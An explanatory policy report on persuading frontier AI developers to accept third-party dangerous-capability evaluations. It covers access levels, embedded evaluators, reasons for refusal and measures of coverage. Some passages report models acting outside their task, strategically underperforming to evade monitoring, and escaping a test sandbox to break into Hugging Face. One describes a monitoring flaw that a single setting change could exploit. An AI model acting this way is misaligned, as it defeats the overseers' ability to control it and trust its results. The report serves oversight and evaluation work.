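# Getting reluctant developers to submit to independent AI evaluation

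## Dangerous-capability evaluation and which developers take part

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model could help cause severe harm, for example by breaking into computer networks, coaching someone through making a biological weapon, or acting outside human control. These tests matter most for frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, considers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind the clear leaders and says that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are also building frontier models.

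The leading companies test their own models. Some also accept third-party evaluation by a government institute, non-profit or firm that they do not own or direct. Others refuse it, delay it or give the evaluators little access or information. A holdout is a developer that declines an evaluation its competitors accept. The US government spent part of 2026 trying to persuade one holdout to take part.

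### How a test works

A common cyber test is based on capture the flag, a game that human hackers play. The evaluator sets up a computer with a deliberate weakness and hides a short string of text, the flag, where an ordinary user could not reach it. The model gets a command line, some standard hacking tools and the instruction to find the flag. A program sends the model's commands to the computer and returns the output, so the model can scan the system, guess at the weakness, try something, read the error message and try again. The model solves a challenge by submitting the correct string, and its score is the share of challenges it solves.

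Much of the skill lies in elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, reviewed nine developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). According to the index, Meta gave its Muse Spark model a full security-testing version of the Linux operating system, let it install further software, and allowed up to 100 guesses at the flag per challenge. Meta also counted results over as many as thirty attempts. Allowing only one guess and no extra tools would have made the model look weaker and safer. Evaluators often also ask for a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse, because they can't see what a model is able to do when it refuses a task.

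The choice of test matters at least as much. In Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), the successor model solved 92.9 per cent of Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag problems, with a single attempt at each. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved all of them. On a harder benchmark, CyScenarioBench, Muse Spark 1.1 scored 0.5 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 26 per cent. The two models would look similar to someone who saw only the Cybench scores, while the CyScenarioBench scores alone would make Meta's look nearly harmless. Meta published both sets of scores and concluded that, without safeguards, it could not rule out "high risk" in cybersecurity. It added safeguards that it judged had cut the risk to "moderate or lower", and released the model in July 2026.

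To find out whether a model helps a novice in a biology laboratory, an evaluator has to run an uplift trial. One group of people works with the model, a control group has only the internet, and the evaluator compares how far each gets. Panoplia Laboratories ran a randomised uplift trial on models including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Such trials come closer than any quiz to measuring the danger people worry about. But the Future of Life Institute found none reported for the flagship model of any of the nine developers it reviewed in mid-2026, although Anthropic had run them on its previous model.

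### Why a developer's own test is not enough

Meta chose the tests in the cyber example, decided how hard to push the model, set the threshold for "high risk" and judged its own safeguards good enough. Nothing suggests that it did any of this badly. But an alarming result can delay an expensive launch, and the Future of Life Institute argues that developers who design their own evaluations and control what is disclosed have an ongoing incentive to pick lenient conditions or under-report what they find. Regulators, investors and the public have to trust the results. They have even less to check in biology, where a company can withhold the details on the ground that publishing them would be dangerous.

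Self-reported results may also overstate what models can do. A commentator quoted in Axios' *AI+ Government* pointed out that labs have economic incentives to trumpet their models' capabilities, and counted this as one more reason for the government to be able to evaluate them. This is a good argument, because readers cannot correct for bias in a self-reported result if they don't know whether it is too reassuring or too impressive.

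Some developers report hardly any dangerous-capability results. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of any test of whether the flagship models of xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba or Mistral could speed up AI research itself. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral also disclosed nothing about elicitation.

In-house testing is still useful because a developer's staff know the model, can retrain it for a test, and do not lose their access after two or three weeks. Outside evaluators check that work and add to it, but they could not easily replace it.

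### Evaluations, audits and ratings

An evaluation tests what a model can do, while an audit checks whether the developer follows its stated controls and procedures. People often blur the two by using "audit" for any outside scrutiny of an AI company. Under Illinois's SB 315, for instance, large frontier developers must hire an outside auditor every year from January 2028, and the auditor must state whether the developer substantially complied with its duties under its own safety framework. A company could therefore pass such an audit with a dangerous model, provided it had done what it promised, or fail one with a harmless model.

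A safety rating is a grade or score that lets outsiders compare companies or products. For the Future of Life Institute's rating, a panel of seven experts grades developers from A to F on 37 indicators, using public documents, published benchmark results and the companies' answers to a survey. A rating can draw on evaluations and audits, but it is limited by the information they provide.

The difference between an audit and an evaluation matters in practice at the end of 2026. The six signatories of a voluntary White House accord (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five dated commitments, including an internal safety team and a board review. The list includes no outside test of a model and no deadline for the auditors to finish,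 so a company could hire its auditor on time and still refuse all outside evaluators.

In a hybrid approach, independent experts verify that a developer ran its in-house evaluations properly and interpreted the results correctly. The Future of Life Institute looked for this at all nine developers and found no mention of it.

### The evaluators

In the United States, the main government evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Press reports had begun to call it CAISSI by November 2026. It concentrates on national security, and ExecutiveGov reports that it has done more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently give it versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft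 and xAI models* (2026) reports that testing under CAISI's newest agreements takes place in classified environments. This suits the subject but leaves the public with little information about the testing.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its work covers both misuse and misbehaviour by the models themselves. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5 includes AISI's "cyber range" tests, which use a simulated network instead of a single machine. AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a minority of cases the model pursued actions outside its task, including simulated attacks on a software supply chain, even after the testers had made the limits explicit.

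METR is a non-profit that studies how much models can do on their own, especially in AI research. METR says it takes no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it access and computing credits. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly from Anthropic's own information, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran a few tests itself. Anthropic then reported that METR's findings were consistent with its own assessment. Both assessments drew heavily on the same data, which makes their agreement weaker evidence, but it still has some value because METR could question a member of Anthropic's staff and was free to disagree.

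Apollo Research tests whether models scheme, which includes deceiving the people they work for and deliberately doing badly on tests. Deliberate underperformance could make the results of every other evaluation unreliable. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra could strategically underperform without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. Apollo has tested models for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

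Commercial firms also test models. Irregular, a security firm, has tested models for OpenAI and Meta, while Dreadnode and Vaultis have worked for Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that they pay outside testers or offer to, and that the money never depends on the findings. Ownership can be a harder problem than fees. Meta's outside testers for Muse Spark included Scale AI, and Meta had paid $14 billion for a stake in that company (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*). It is therefore doubtful whether Scale AI counts as a third party.

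### Who takes part in December 2026

In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for evaluations before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements since August 2024, when the centre was still the US AI Safety Institute. The table lists these agreements and the White House accord alongside the record of outside testing, which comes from the companies' reports, METR and the Future of Life Institute, whose evidence runs to 3 June 2026. Several developers have released newer flagship models since then, so the table also gives an earlier model where nothing is known about the latest one.

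| Developer | US government agreement | Outside evaluator of the latest flagship | Tested before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | CAISI; White House accord | GPT-6.2 Astra: unknown. GPT-6 Astra: AISI, Apollo Research | Unknown for both; yes for GPT-5.5 |
| Anthropic | CAISI; White House accord | Claude Mythos 5.2: METR | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | CAISI; White House accord (as Google) | Newest Gemini: unknown. Gemini 3.1 Pro: Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Unknown for the newest; yes for Gemini 3.1 Pro |
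| Meta | CAISI: unknown; White House accord | Muse Wonder: unknown. Muse Spark: Apollo Research, Irregular and others | Unknown for Muse Wonder; yes for Muse Spark |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | CAISI; White House accord (as SpaceX) | Newest Grok: unknown. Grok 4.1: no evaluator specified | Unknown |
| Microsoft | CAISI; not in the accord | Unknown | Unknown |
| Amazon | CAISI: unknown; not in the accord | Unknown | Unknown |
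| Mistral | Unknown | Mistral Large 3: none on public record | No public record of it |
| DeepSeek | Unknown | V4: none on public record. V3 and R1: METR | No public record for V4; METR tested V3 and R1 after release |
| Alibaba | Unknown | Qwen 3.5 Max: none on public record. An earlier Qwen: METR | No public record for 3.5 Max; METR tested the earlier Qwen after release |
| Moonshot | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
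| Z.ai | Unknown | GLM 5: no pre-release evaluator | No; Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it commissioned no such test |

Meta's entry is "unknown" because no announcement that it has signed a federal review agreement has come to light. In June 2026, when the Trump administration was pressing the company to submit its models for review, *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) described it as the lone holdout among major US developers. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported Meta's reply that it hoped to sign soon. Checking is no easier now, because the government did not release the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. Meta did sign the White House accord, but that commits it to hiring an auditor, not to letting CAISI test its models.

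Meta has been only partly a holdout. It let several outside bodies examine Muse Spark, and they finished before the model went into broad use inside the company. OpenAI's outside testers finished their work on GPT-5.5 only after broad internal use had begun. Testing "before release" can therefore end before or after broad internal use begins, and for a model that might cause trouble inside its developer's own systems, the date of internal use may be the one that matters.

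Anthropic is the only one of the twelve developers with a publicly named outside evaluator that tested its current flagship before release. METR (2026) dated its observations on Mythos 5.2 to 23 September, and the model came out on 9 November. METR thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research. The result also bears on Fable, the version Anthropic sells to everyone, because *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as one underlying model with different safeguards.

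Some of the other eleven may have been tested without public disclosure. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some findings stay internal because the evaluators prefer it, and gave certain CAISI and AISI tests as examples. CAISI may well have examined current models from several companies in the table. But an undisclosed test cannot reassure customers or put pressure on competitors that have refused testing.

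METR's published list shows the same unevenness. METR marks twelve of the fifteen model reports on the list as partnerships, all with OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, which METR tested after release without the companies' involvement. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, though questions remain about the science and the evaluators' independence. This expansion deepens testing at the companies that already take part most, but it does little for coverage, the share of frontier developers and models that third parties evaluate to a stated standard.

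Evaluations also go out of date, because each applies to one model and the models change every few months. METR's summaries for Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 came about ten weeks apart. Meta released its first Muse Spark in April 2026 and Muse Wonder in October, with two updates in between, so the well-documented outside tests of the first model now apply to a product Meta has replaced.

New Car Assessment Programmes (NCAPs), which crash-test cars and publish comparative safety ratings, came to cover most cars in their main markets despite resistance from manufacturers. NCAPs and their allies could test cars without the makers' consent, publish the ratings, draw attention to refusals, and seek support from large buyers and eventually the law. It is unclear which of these methods would work on an AI company that can keep its product on its own servers and replace it within ten weeks.

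## What submitting involves and why developers refuse

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers decides how much of it outsiders see. Two companies can both say they accept outside testing and mean very different things. One may give a tester a few days with the finished product, while the other provides unreleased versions, internal test results and a desk in its office.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) describes these differences in terms of access to the model, information about it, and time to test it. The paper combines the three into access levels, AL1 to AL3, so that companies and evaluators can state how much access an evaluator had. The levels are based on public accounts of past evaluations, and some companies may have given more access privately.

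### Model access, information and time

With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers, sometimes along with the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). The evaluator can still get more than a customer does. The developer may provide a helpful-only version of the model or checkpoints (copies saved during training), or let the evaluator switch off the classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous prompts and answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the numbers inside the model and the ability to fine-tune it, or train it further on data the evaluator chooses. White-box access lets the evaluator inspect the whole model, including its activations (the values it computes while processing a prompt) and its gradients (which show how small internal changes would affect the result).

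Seeing inside a model helps partly because sampling its answers can miss rare ones. Suppose a model would write out one particular set of dangerous instructions once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who collects 100 answers has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing them, because 0.999 to the power of 100 is roughly 0.905, but a malicious user might well try thousands of times. With grey-box access, the evaluator can look up log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next piece of text. Adding these up over the dangerous instructions gives a total that can be converted into the one-in-1,000 figure. The method only works for text that the evaluator has thought of.

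A little fine-tuning can bring out abilities that a model has but does not show, whether because it was trained to refuse or because it is underperforming on purpose. This gives the evaluator a more reliable upper limit on what the model could do in the wrong hands.

Information about a model changes how an evaluator interprets its scores. A model may fail a biology question because it does not know the answer, or because the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) tells it not to answer. Charnock and colleagues cover information about the training data, the settings under which the model will run, the developer's own evaluations, and its safeguards. A developer can be more or less open about each of these. It might offer only an assurance about its own evaluations, as OpenAI did when it told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Or it could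 share full reports and transcripts, which would let the evaluator see whether a low score came from a weak model or a weak test.

Evaluators also need enough time. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term, but it treats at least 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations. Apollo Research and AISI had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In three weeks or less, evaluators can run existing tests but usually can't design new ones, build the software that a model needs to perform well, or repeat tests that went wrong.

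| Level | What the evaluator gets | Time | What it can conclude | What it cannot conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, including helpful-only versions, checkpoints and chains of thought; basic information, with more detail on safeguards | At least 20 business days | That the model has an obvious dangerous ability or an obvious gap in its safeguards | That a model which showed no danger has none |
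| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning, log-probabilities and control over how the model picks its words; the developer's test methods and run-time settings | At least 20 business days | Roughly how much a determined misuser could get out of the model | That the model has no hidden behaviour, or that the developer's own results are right |
| AL3 | AL2 plus activations, gradients and direct access to classifiers; a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | The most accurate estimate available, with evidence on deliberate underperformance and a check on the developer's claims | That danger is absent for certain, or that the company handles the model safely in its own offices |

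At AL1, a positive finding is much stronger evidence than a negative one. An evaluator who gets a model to plan a working cyberattack has shown that the model can do it, but if the evaluator fails, a better prompt might have succeeded. A developer that grants AL1 and then advertises that outsiders found nothing is claiming more than the test can support.

Giving evaluators more of one kind of access only partly makes up for giving them less of another. Log-probabilities save time because an evaluator needs fewer samples to get a precise result. But a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone planted during training, is very hard to find by sending prompts, even for an evaluator who has the full dataset.

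In January 2026, the access developers gave evaluators was somewhere between AL1 and AL2, though they often allowed less time than AL1 requires. OpenAI and Anthropic had given AISI and CAISI several versions of their safety classifiers and explained how these worked and where they were weak. No company appeared to have disclosed more about its training data than AL1 requires, and no outside evaluator had tried full white-box methods on a closed model. Charnock and colleagues nevertheless consider AL2 "clearly within reach".

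### Evaluators inside the company

The access levels cover examining a model, but some dangers depend on how a company uses its models before outsiders know the models exist. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the final version before release could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

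*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting evaluators inside the company, with access to internal systems, staff and documents comparable to that of an employee doing similar work. METR had tried this at Anthropic in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. The system monitored only traffic labelled as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that it escaped monitoring. Prompts sent from outside would not have revealed this flaw, which METR called "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure.

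The second attempt followed the Hugging Face break-in. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six. Even then, they could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents.

In their September proposal, Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators be present at the developer continuously instead of visiting. They compare this to the arrangement at US nuclear plants, each of which has at least two resident government inspectors. Evaluators would examine how the company monitors its agents, what it permits them to do, and whether its models stay aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals their developers intended. They would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive details but not unfavourable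 findings, and serious unresolved concerns would go to its board. A fixed-length visit is easier to plan, and so easier to agree to, but it ends on schedule even if the evaluator has just found something odd. If the developer also picks the date, it can invite evaluators when it expects favourable findings.

Anthropic has gone furthest towards this. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI followed on 16 November with a more limited programme. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists the assessors as METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months.

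Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that Transluce's six weeks of access are "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI decides on every request for more access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, objecting that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two assessors seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

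Assessors may also face limits on what they can publish. Under terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo may not publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but sees a retreat from the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. That assessment seems right. The assessors will still see training checkpoints and monitoring records that an ordinary pre-release test leaves out, and Transluce will publish which of its requests OpenAI declined.

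### Theft of model secrets

The most obvious reason to refuse is that a frontier model is worth a great deal of money and an evaluator might leak it, copy it or lose the password. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, take this worry apart. Their report comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, and draws on 39 experts, some of them from frontier developers. Google supported the project. Its centrepiece is an access–risk matrix, which sets eight kinds of access against eight risks. A "high" rating means that the access is a main route to the harm, and that an attacker without it would find the attack much harder. Part of the matrix looks like this:

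| Kind of access | Theft of the model | Reconstruction of the developer's methods | Tampering with the model | Bypassing its safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts and reading outputs | Medium | Low | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | Not applicable | High | High | Medium |
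| Training data | Not applicable | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Evaluation data and results | Not applicable | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

Every kind of access carries some risk. Even someone who can only send prompts may collect enough answers to train an imitation of the model, which is called distillation. But paying customers can try this too. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of doing so through the ordinary commercial interface, and refusing evaluators would not have protected against that.

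Hurel and colleagues consider the power to change a model's internals the most dangerous kind of access overall. Yet fine-tuning, which is one way of changing a model, belongs to AL2, an access level that Charnock and colleagues think is unlikely to pose significant security risks. The risk depends largely on which copy the evaluator changes. Hurel and colleagues recommend confining fine-tuning to a sandbox, an isolated environment, and tampering with a copy that no customer will use does little harm. Someone could still steal the evaluator's password and use the altered copy, so the developer also needs strong authentication and passwords that expire automatically.

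The ratings are expert judgements, and the report describes some of the threats as hypothetical. Most of its real examples do not involve evaluators. For example, one concerns a former Google employee whom US prosecutors accused of stealing trade secrets. The closest case is LLaMA, which Meta sent to approved researchers in 2023 and which soon appeared in full on a public file-sharing network. But Meta had given out the model itself. An evaluator can do even white-box work through a controlled interface or on the company's premises, without the parameters leaving the developer's servers.

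Other remedies, already used in banking and defence, include personnel screening, activity logs, confidentiality agreements, company laptops and escorts for visitors. Evaluators who work for several developers could carry know-how from one to another, so Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. A developer's own engineers may be free to move straight to a competitor, so an evaluator bound by such a rule could pose less risk than they do.

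Testing can also do damage directly, as when a misconfigured cybersecurity test of a Meta model led to a breach at another company in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had similar failures in their internal testing, so excluding outsiders would not remove this danger either. Better procedures address most of the security objection. Security concerns can justify starting with black-box access or requiring the evaluator to work at the developer's office, but they hardly justify refusing all outside testing.

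### Leaks of hazardous findings

Transcripts from a dangerous-capability evaluation may contain working methods for bypassing a model's safeguards or details about particular pathogens, so the matrix rates accidental exposure of evaluation results as high.

The usual answer is to let the evaluator see the material and publish only the conclusions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines part of an Anthropic risk report. For that review, METR had access to five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR also tries to mark where its conclusions depend on evidence that the public cannot see. Readers still have to trust METR, but they are no longer relying only on Anthropic.

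Publishing a way round a safeguard before the developer has repaired it would help attackers. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is reasonable if that time is limited. Otherwise, a developer could keep an embarrassing result private by never finishing the repair. A developer could also use redaction to hide such a result, and the best protection is for the evaluator to state publicly when a redaction has weakened its report.

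Hazardous findings are a good reason to restrict publication, but not to refuse a test. Anthropic shares the worry about such findings but treats it as a reason to let outside evaluators in. It says some of its safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Because it cannot show everyone the evidence, it shows a few people who can report what they make of it.

### Delay and staff cost

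If a company released a new model every ten weeks, a test of twenty business days, or four weeks, that began only when a model was finished would take up 40 per cent of the time between releases. That delay would matter to a company racing its competitors.

Most of the delay is avoidable. Evaluators can work on checkpoints while training continues, and OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says the company has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. But the model may change before release. For the o3 launch, OpenAI gave testers both early checkpoints and the final candidates. Evaluators with both can build and debug their tests early, then use the last days to check whether the results still hold.

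Even with a good schedule, an alarming result may delay the launch. Testing before release is partly meant to allow this, and a developer that objects to such a delay is objecting to evaluation itself.

Staff costs are a smaller problem. Somebody has to negotiate the contract, set up accounts, supervise visitors and answer questions, and the people who know how to do this securely are usually busy. Standard contracts and a single liaison officer would help, and much of the remaining work is like onboarding a new employee. The expense is probably harder for a small developer to bear than for Google or Meta.

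The shortage of evaluators may be harder to fix. Charnock and colleagues expect embedded assessments to burden evaluators relatively more than developers, because few organisations are qualified to do them. If every reluctant developer agreed at once, evaluators would have to move staff from other tests or spend less time on each company. Growing demand should eventually attract more evaluators.

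### Legal exposure and competitors who skip the test

Once an evaluator has written down that a model is dangerous, the developer can no longer say that it did not know. The document may also end up in court. After a data breach at the US bank Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to produce a security consultant's forensic report. A court could likewise order an AI developer to produce an evaluator's notes. An evaluator's report could also contradict what the developer has told the public about its safeguards.

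The September proposal offers some protection. Evaluators could promise to warn the developer when someone demands their records, and to ask the court to keep sensitive parts confidential. The developer could check a report for errors and publish a reply. Charnock and colleagues also mention exit clauses, which would let a developer withdraw before publication. Exit clauses would reduce the risk but aren't worth it, because the public would then see mostly the results that developers were willing to have published.

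In-house tests also create records that a court can demand, so an outside evaluation adds legal risk mainly where it finds something the developer missed or would have preferred to keep quiet. But those findings are what make outside evaluation worth having. Charnock and colleagues accept this and say that developers will largely have to bear the risk.

Competition makes developers more reluctant to submit. Under a voluntary scheme, only the companies that submit take on the legal and reputational risk. If the test also takes time, a competitor that stays out may launch first. So even a developer that thinks everyone should submit has some reason not to be the only one.

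A simple inequality shows why better procedure will not be enough. A developer that follows its own interest submits when

G + R > C + pL

where G is what it gains from the test, such as early warning of flaws and the trust of customers, and R is what refusing would cost it. C is the cost of the test in security, time and staff. The last term is the probability p of a damaging finding multiplied by the loss L that the finding would cause.

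In an invented example, G is 5, C is 2 and L is 30, all in millions of dollars, p is 20 per cent, and refusing costs nothing. The developer refuses because the expected cost of submitting is 8 (2 plus 20 per cent of 30), which exceeds the gain of 5. Perfect procedure could bring C down to zero, but the expected cost would still be 6. A developer that saw only a 5 per cent chance of a damaging finding would face an expected cost of 3.5 and submit. A purely voluntary scheme therefore tends to attract the companies that expect to pass.

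Secure access, controlled publication, early checkpoints and standard contracts can deal with most of the worries about secrets, hazardous findings, scheduling and staff. They do much less about the fear of a bad result or of competitors who skip the test. Addressing those fears requires raising R, which is what a developer loses by refusing, or making competitors take the same test so that nobody falls behind by agreeing. The measures that worked on car makers did this, whereas a better confidentiality agreement does not.

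A developer's stated objections may not be its real ones. One that mainly fears a bad result can cite security instead, which sounds more respectable. One way to find out is to offer the developer a short, secure, black-box test on its own premises and see whether it accepts.

### Measuring coverage

A coverage figure means little without the standard a test must meet and a list of the developers and models counted.

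Suppose six of eight frontier developers take part in outside evaluation, so coverage of developers is 75 per cent. If each of the eight releases four models a year and the six participants submit half of theirs, 12 of the 32 models are evaluated, or 37.5 per cent. If only a third of those tests go beyond black-box access, four of the 32 models get deeper testing, or 12.5 per cent. All three figures describe the same industry in the same year, and anyone writing a press release would naturally choose the first.

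In this example, if both holdouts joined on the same terms as everyone else, evaluators would test 16 models, or 50 per cent. If the holdouts stayed out but the six participants submitted everything, evaluators would test 24, or 75 per cent. Pressing existing participants to submit more can thus raise coverage further than winning over the last refusers. But counting models this way treats them all as equally worrying, and a holdout may be refusing because of what its models can do, so it would make sense to report separately on the most capable models.

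Coverage also varies by type of danger, so a model that outsiders have tested only for hacking has no coverage in biology. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) show one way to record this. The institute asked each company whether it had commissioned outside tests of a named model before release, who did them and which risks they covered. Companies could also simply answer "no".

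Models that a company uses only internally are awkward to count because they never appear in a list of releases, yet they may be its most capable. Outsiders can test them. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models. A sensible rule is to count such a model once staff begin to use it widely. If each of the eight developers in the example had one untested internal model, coverage would fall from 37.5 to 30 per cent, or 12 out of 40. Only the companies know how many such models there actually are. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce bars Transluce from publishing results on internal-only models, but Transluce can still put a test on record by disclosing that it is examining at least one.

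An update after release should count as a new model if it could make the old result wrong. Charnock and colleagues list events that should prompt a fresh embedded assessment, and the same list works here. It includes a major gain in capability, more computing power at run time, new tools and changed permissions. Giving a chatbot the ability to run programs would count, for example, but making its tone friendlier would not. If six of the 12 models in the example received an untested update of this kind, only six of the 32 current models, or just under 19 per cent, would have valid results.

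A one-week test meets none of the three access levels, however much of the model the evaluator saw, because each level requires at least 20 business days. If nine of the 12 tests in the example lasted a week, coverage at AL1 or above could not exceed three models out of 32, or about 9 per cent. Evaluators should still publish what they find in a week, because a dangerous ability found quickly is just as real. A one-week test that finds nothing should not count towards coverage.

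## Testing a product without its maker's consent

A tester who can buy a product in a shop can test it even if the maker objects or refuses to help. Consumer groups and crash-test programmes have worked this way for decades, and AI evaluators can do the same with some models. How much they learn depends mainly on whether the model is open-weight, meaning the developer has published its trained parameters (the weights) so that anyone can run, alter and test it.

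### How consumer testers get their products

Consumer Reports, a US non-profit that tests consumer goods, buys everything from cars to toasters at retail, and its shoppers don't say whom they work for, so the maker can't send a specially prepared unit. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, also buys the cars it crashes from dealers, as its *About our tests* explains. It usually picks a typically equipped version and, according to its *Test Vehicle Selection* (2021), counts insurance policies to find the most popular body style.

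IIHS has never needed car makers' permission to test their cars, but makers now sometimes ask for tests it has not planned. Jalopnik's *How Your Car Gets Crash Tested* gives the example of the Top Safety Pick award. IIHS can't retest every car whenever the award criteria change, so a maker that wants the award can request a test and reimburse IIHS for the car. IIHS also bases some ratings on makers' own crash data, if they provide enough video and sensor readings for it to check the result.

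Governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups belong to Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme. Each member pays for the assessment of at least one model a year, according to Euro NCAP's *The Car Selection Explained*, and makers can pay for their own cars to be assessed under the same process. Euro NCAP needs up to four cars per assessment. If the model is already on sale, Euro NCAP generally buys the cars anonymously from dealers and tells the maker once they have reached the laboratory. If the model is not yet on sale, Euro NCAP picks cars at random at the factory or from a list of vehicle numbers.

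A car maker that pays for its own test can't use this arrangement to delay the rating. Under Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025), the rating must come out within six months of the first customers receiving their cars, and a Euro NCAP member may take over the test if it does not. To guard against makers supplying unusually good cars, Euro NCAP repeats the test if inspectors find what look like prototype parts. For the maker's next two models, it then uses stricter methods, such as taking cars from dealers' stock, and waits until at least a month after deliveries begin.

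In April 2025, Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes, where it placed near the top. Meta published a different version for download. An evaluator who downloads the public weights or opens an ordinary customer account gets the same version as other users.

Both crash-test programmes leave some cars untested. IIHS usually skips vehicles over 5,000 pounds and expensive niche models, as PropertyCasualty360 (2017) reported. In Europe, 92 per cent of the models sold in 2019 had a valid Euro NCAP rating and 3 per cent were unrated, according to Capital One's *What Is Euro NCAP*. Sales and budgets seem to explain these gaps better than makers' objections do. Skipping a rarely bought sports car is sensible because it endangers few people. But a little-used AI model could still help somebody carry out an attack, so AI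 evaluators should choose models by what they might be able to do, not by their popularity.

Even Euro NCAP depends partly on carmakers. It will not test a car until the maker has sent the certificate showing that the model passed its legally required tests. Makers need that certificate anyway to sell the car. There is no equivalent document that all AI developers must hold.

### The right to publish the results

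Makers who could not stop a test have sometimes sued over what the tester published. The leading American case is *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union of U. S., Inc.*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1984. In 1970, Consumers Union, the publisher of Consumer Reports, wrote that individual instruments heard through Bose's 901 loudspeakers seemed to wander "about the room". Its testers had actually heard sound moving along the wall between the speakers. The trial court found the sentence false and ruled for Bose.

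The Supreme Court held that Bose could not win just by showing that a statement was false. The Court assumed that Bose also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The author later tried to defend the wording, but this did not prove that he knew it was wrong when he published it. Honest testers can therefore make a mistake without having to pay the manufacturer damages.

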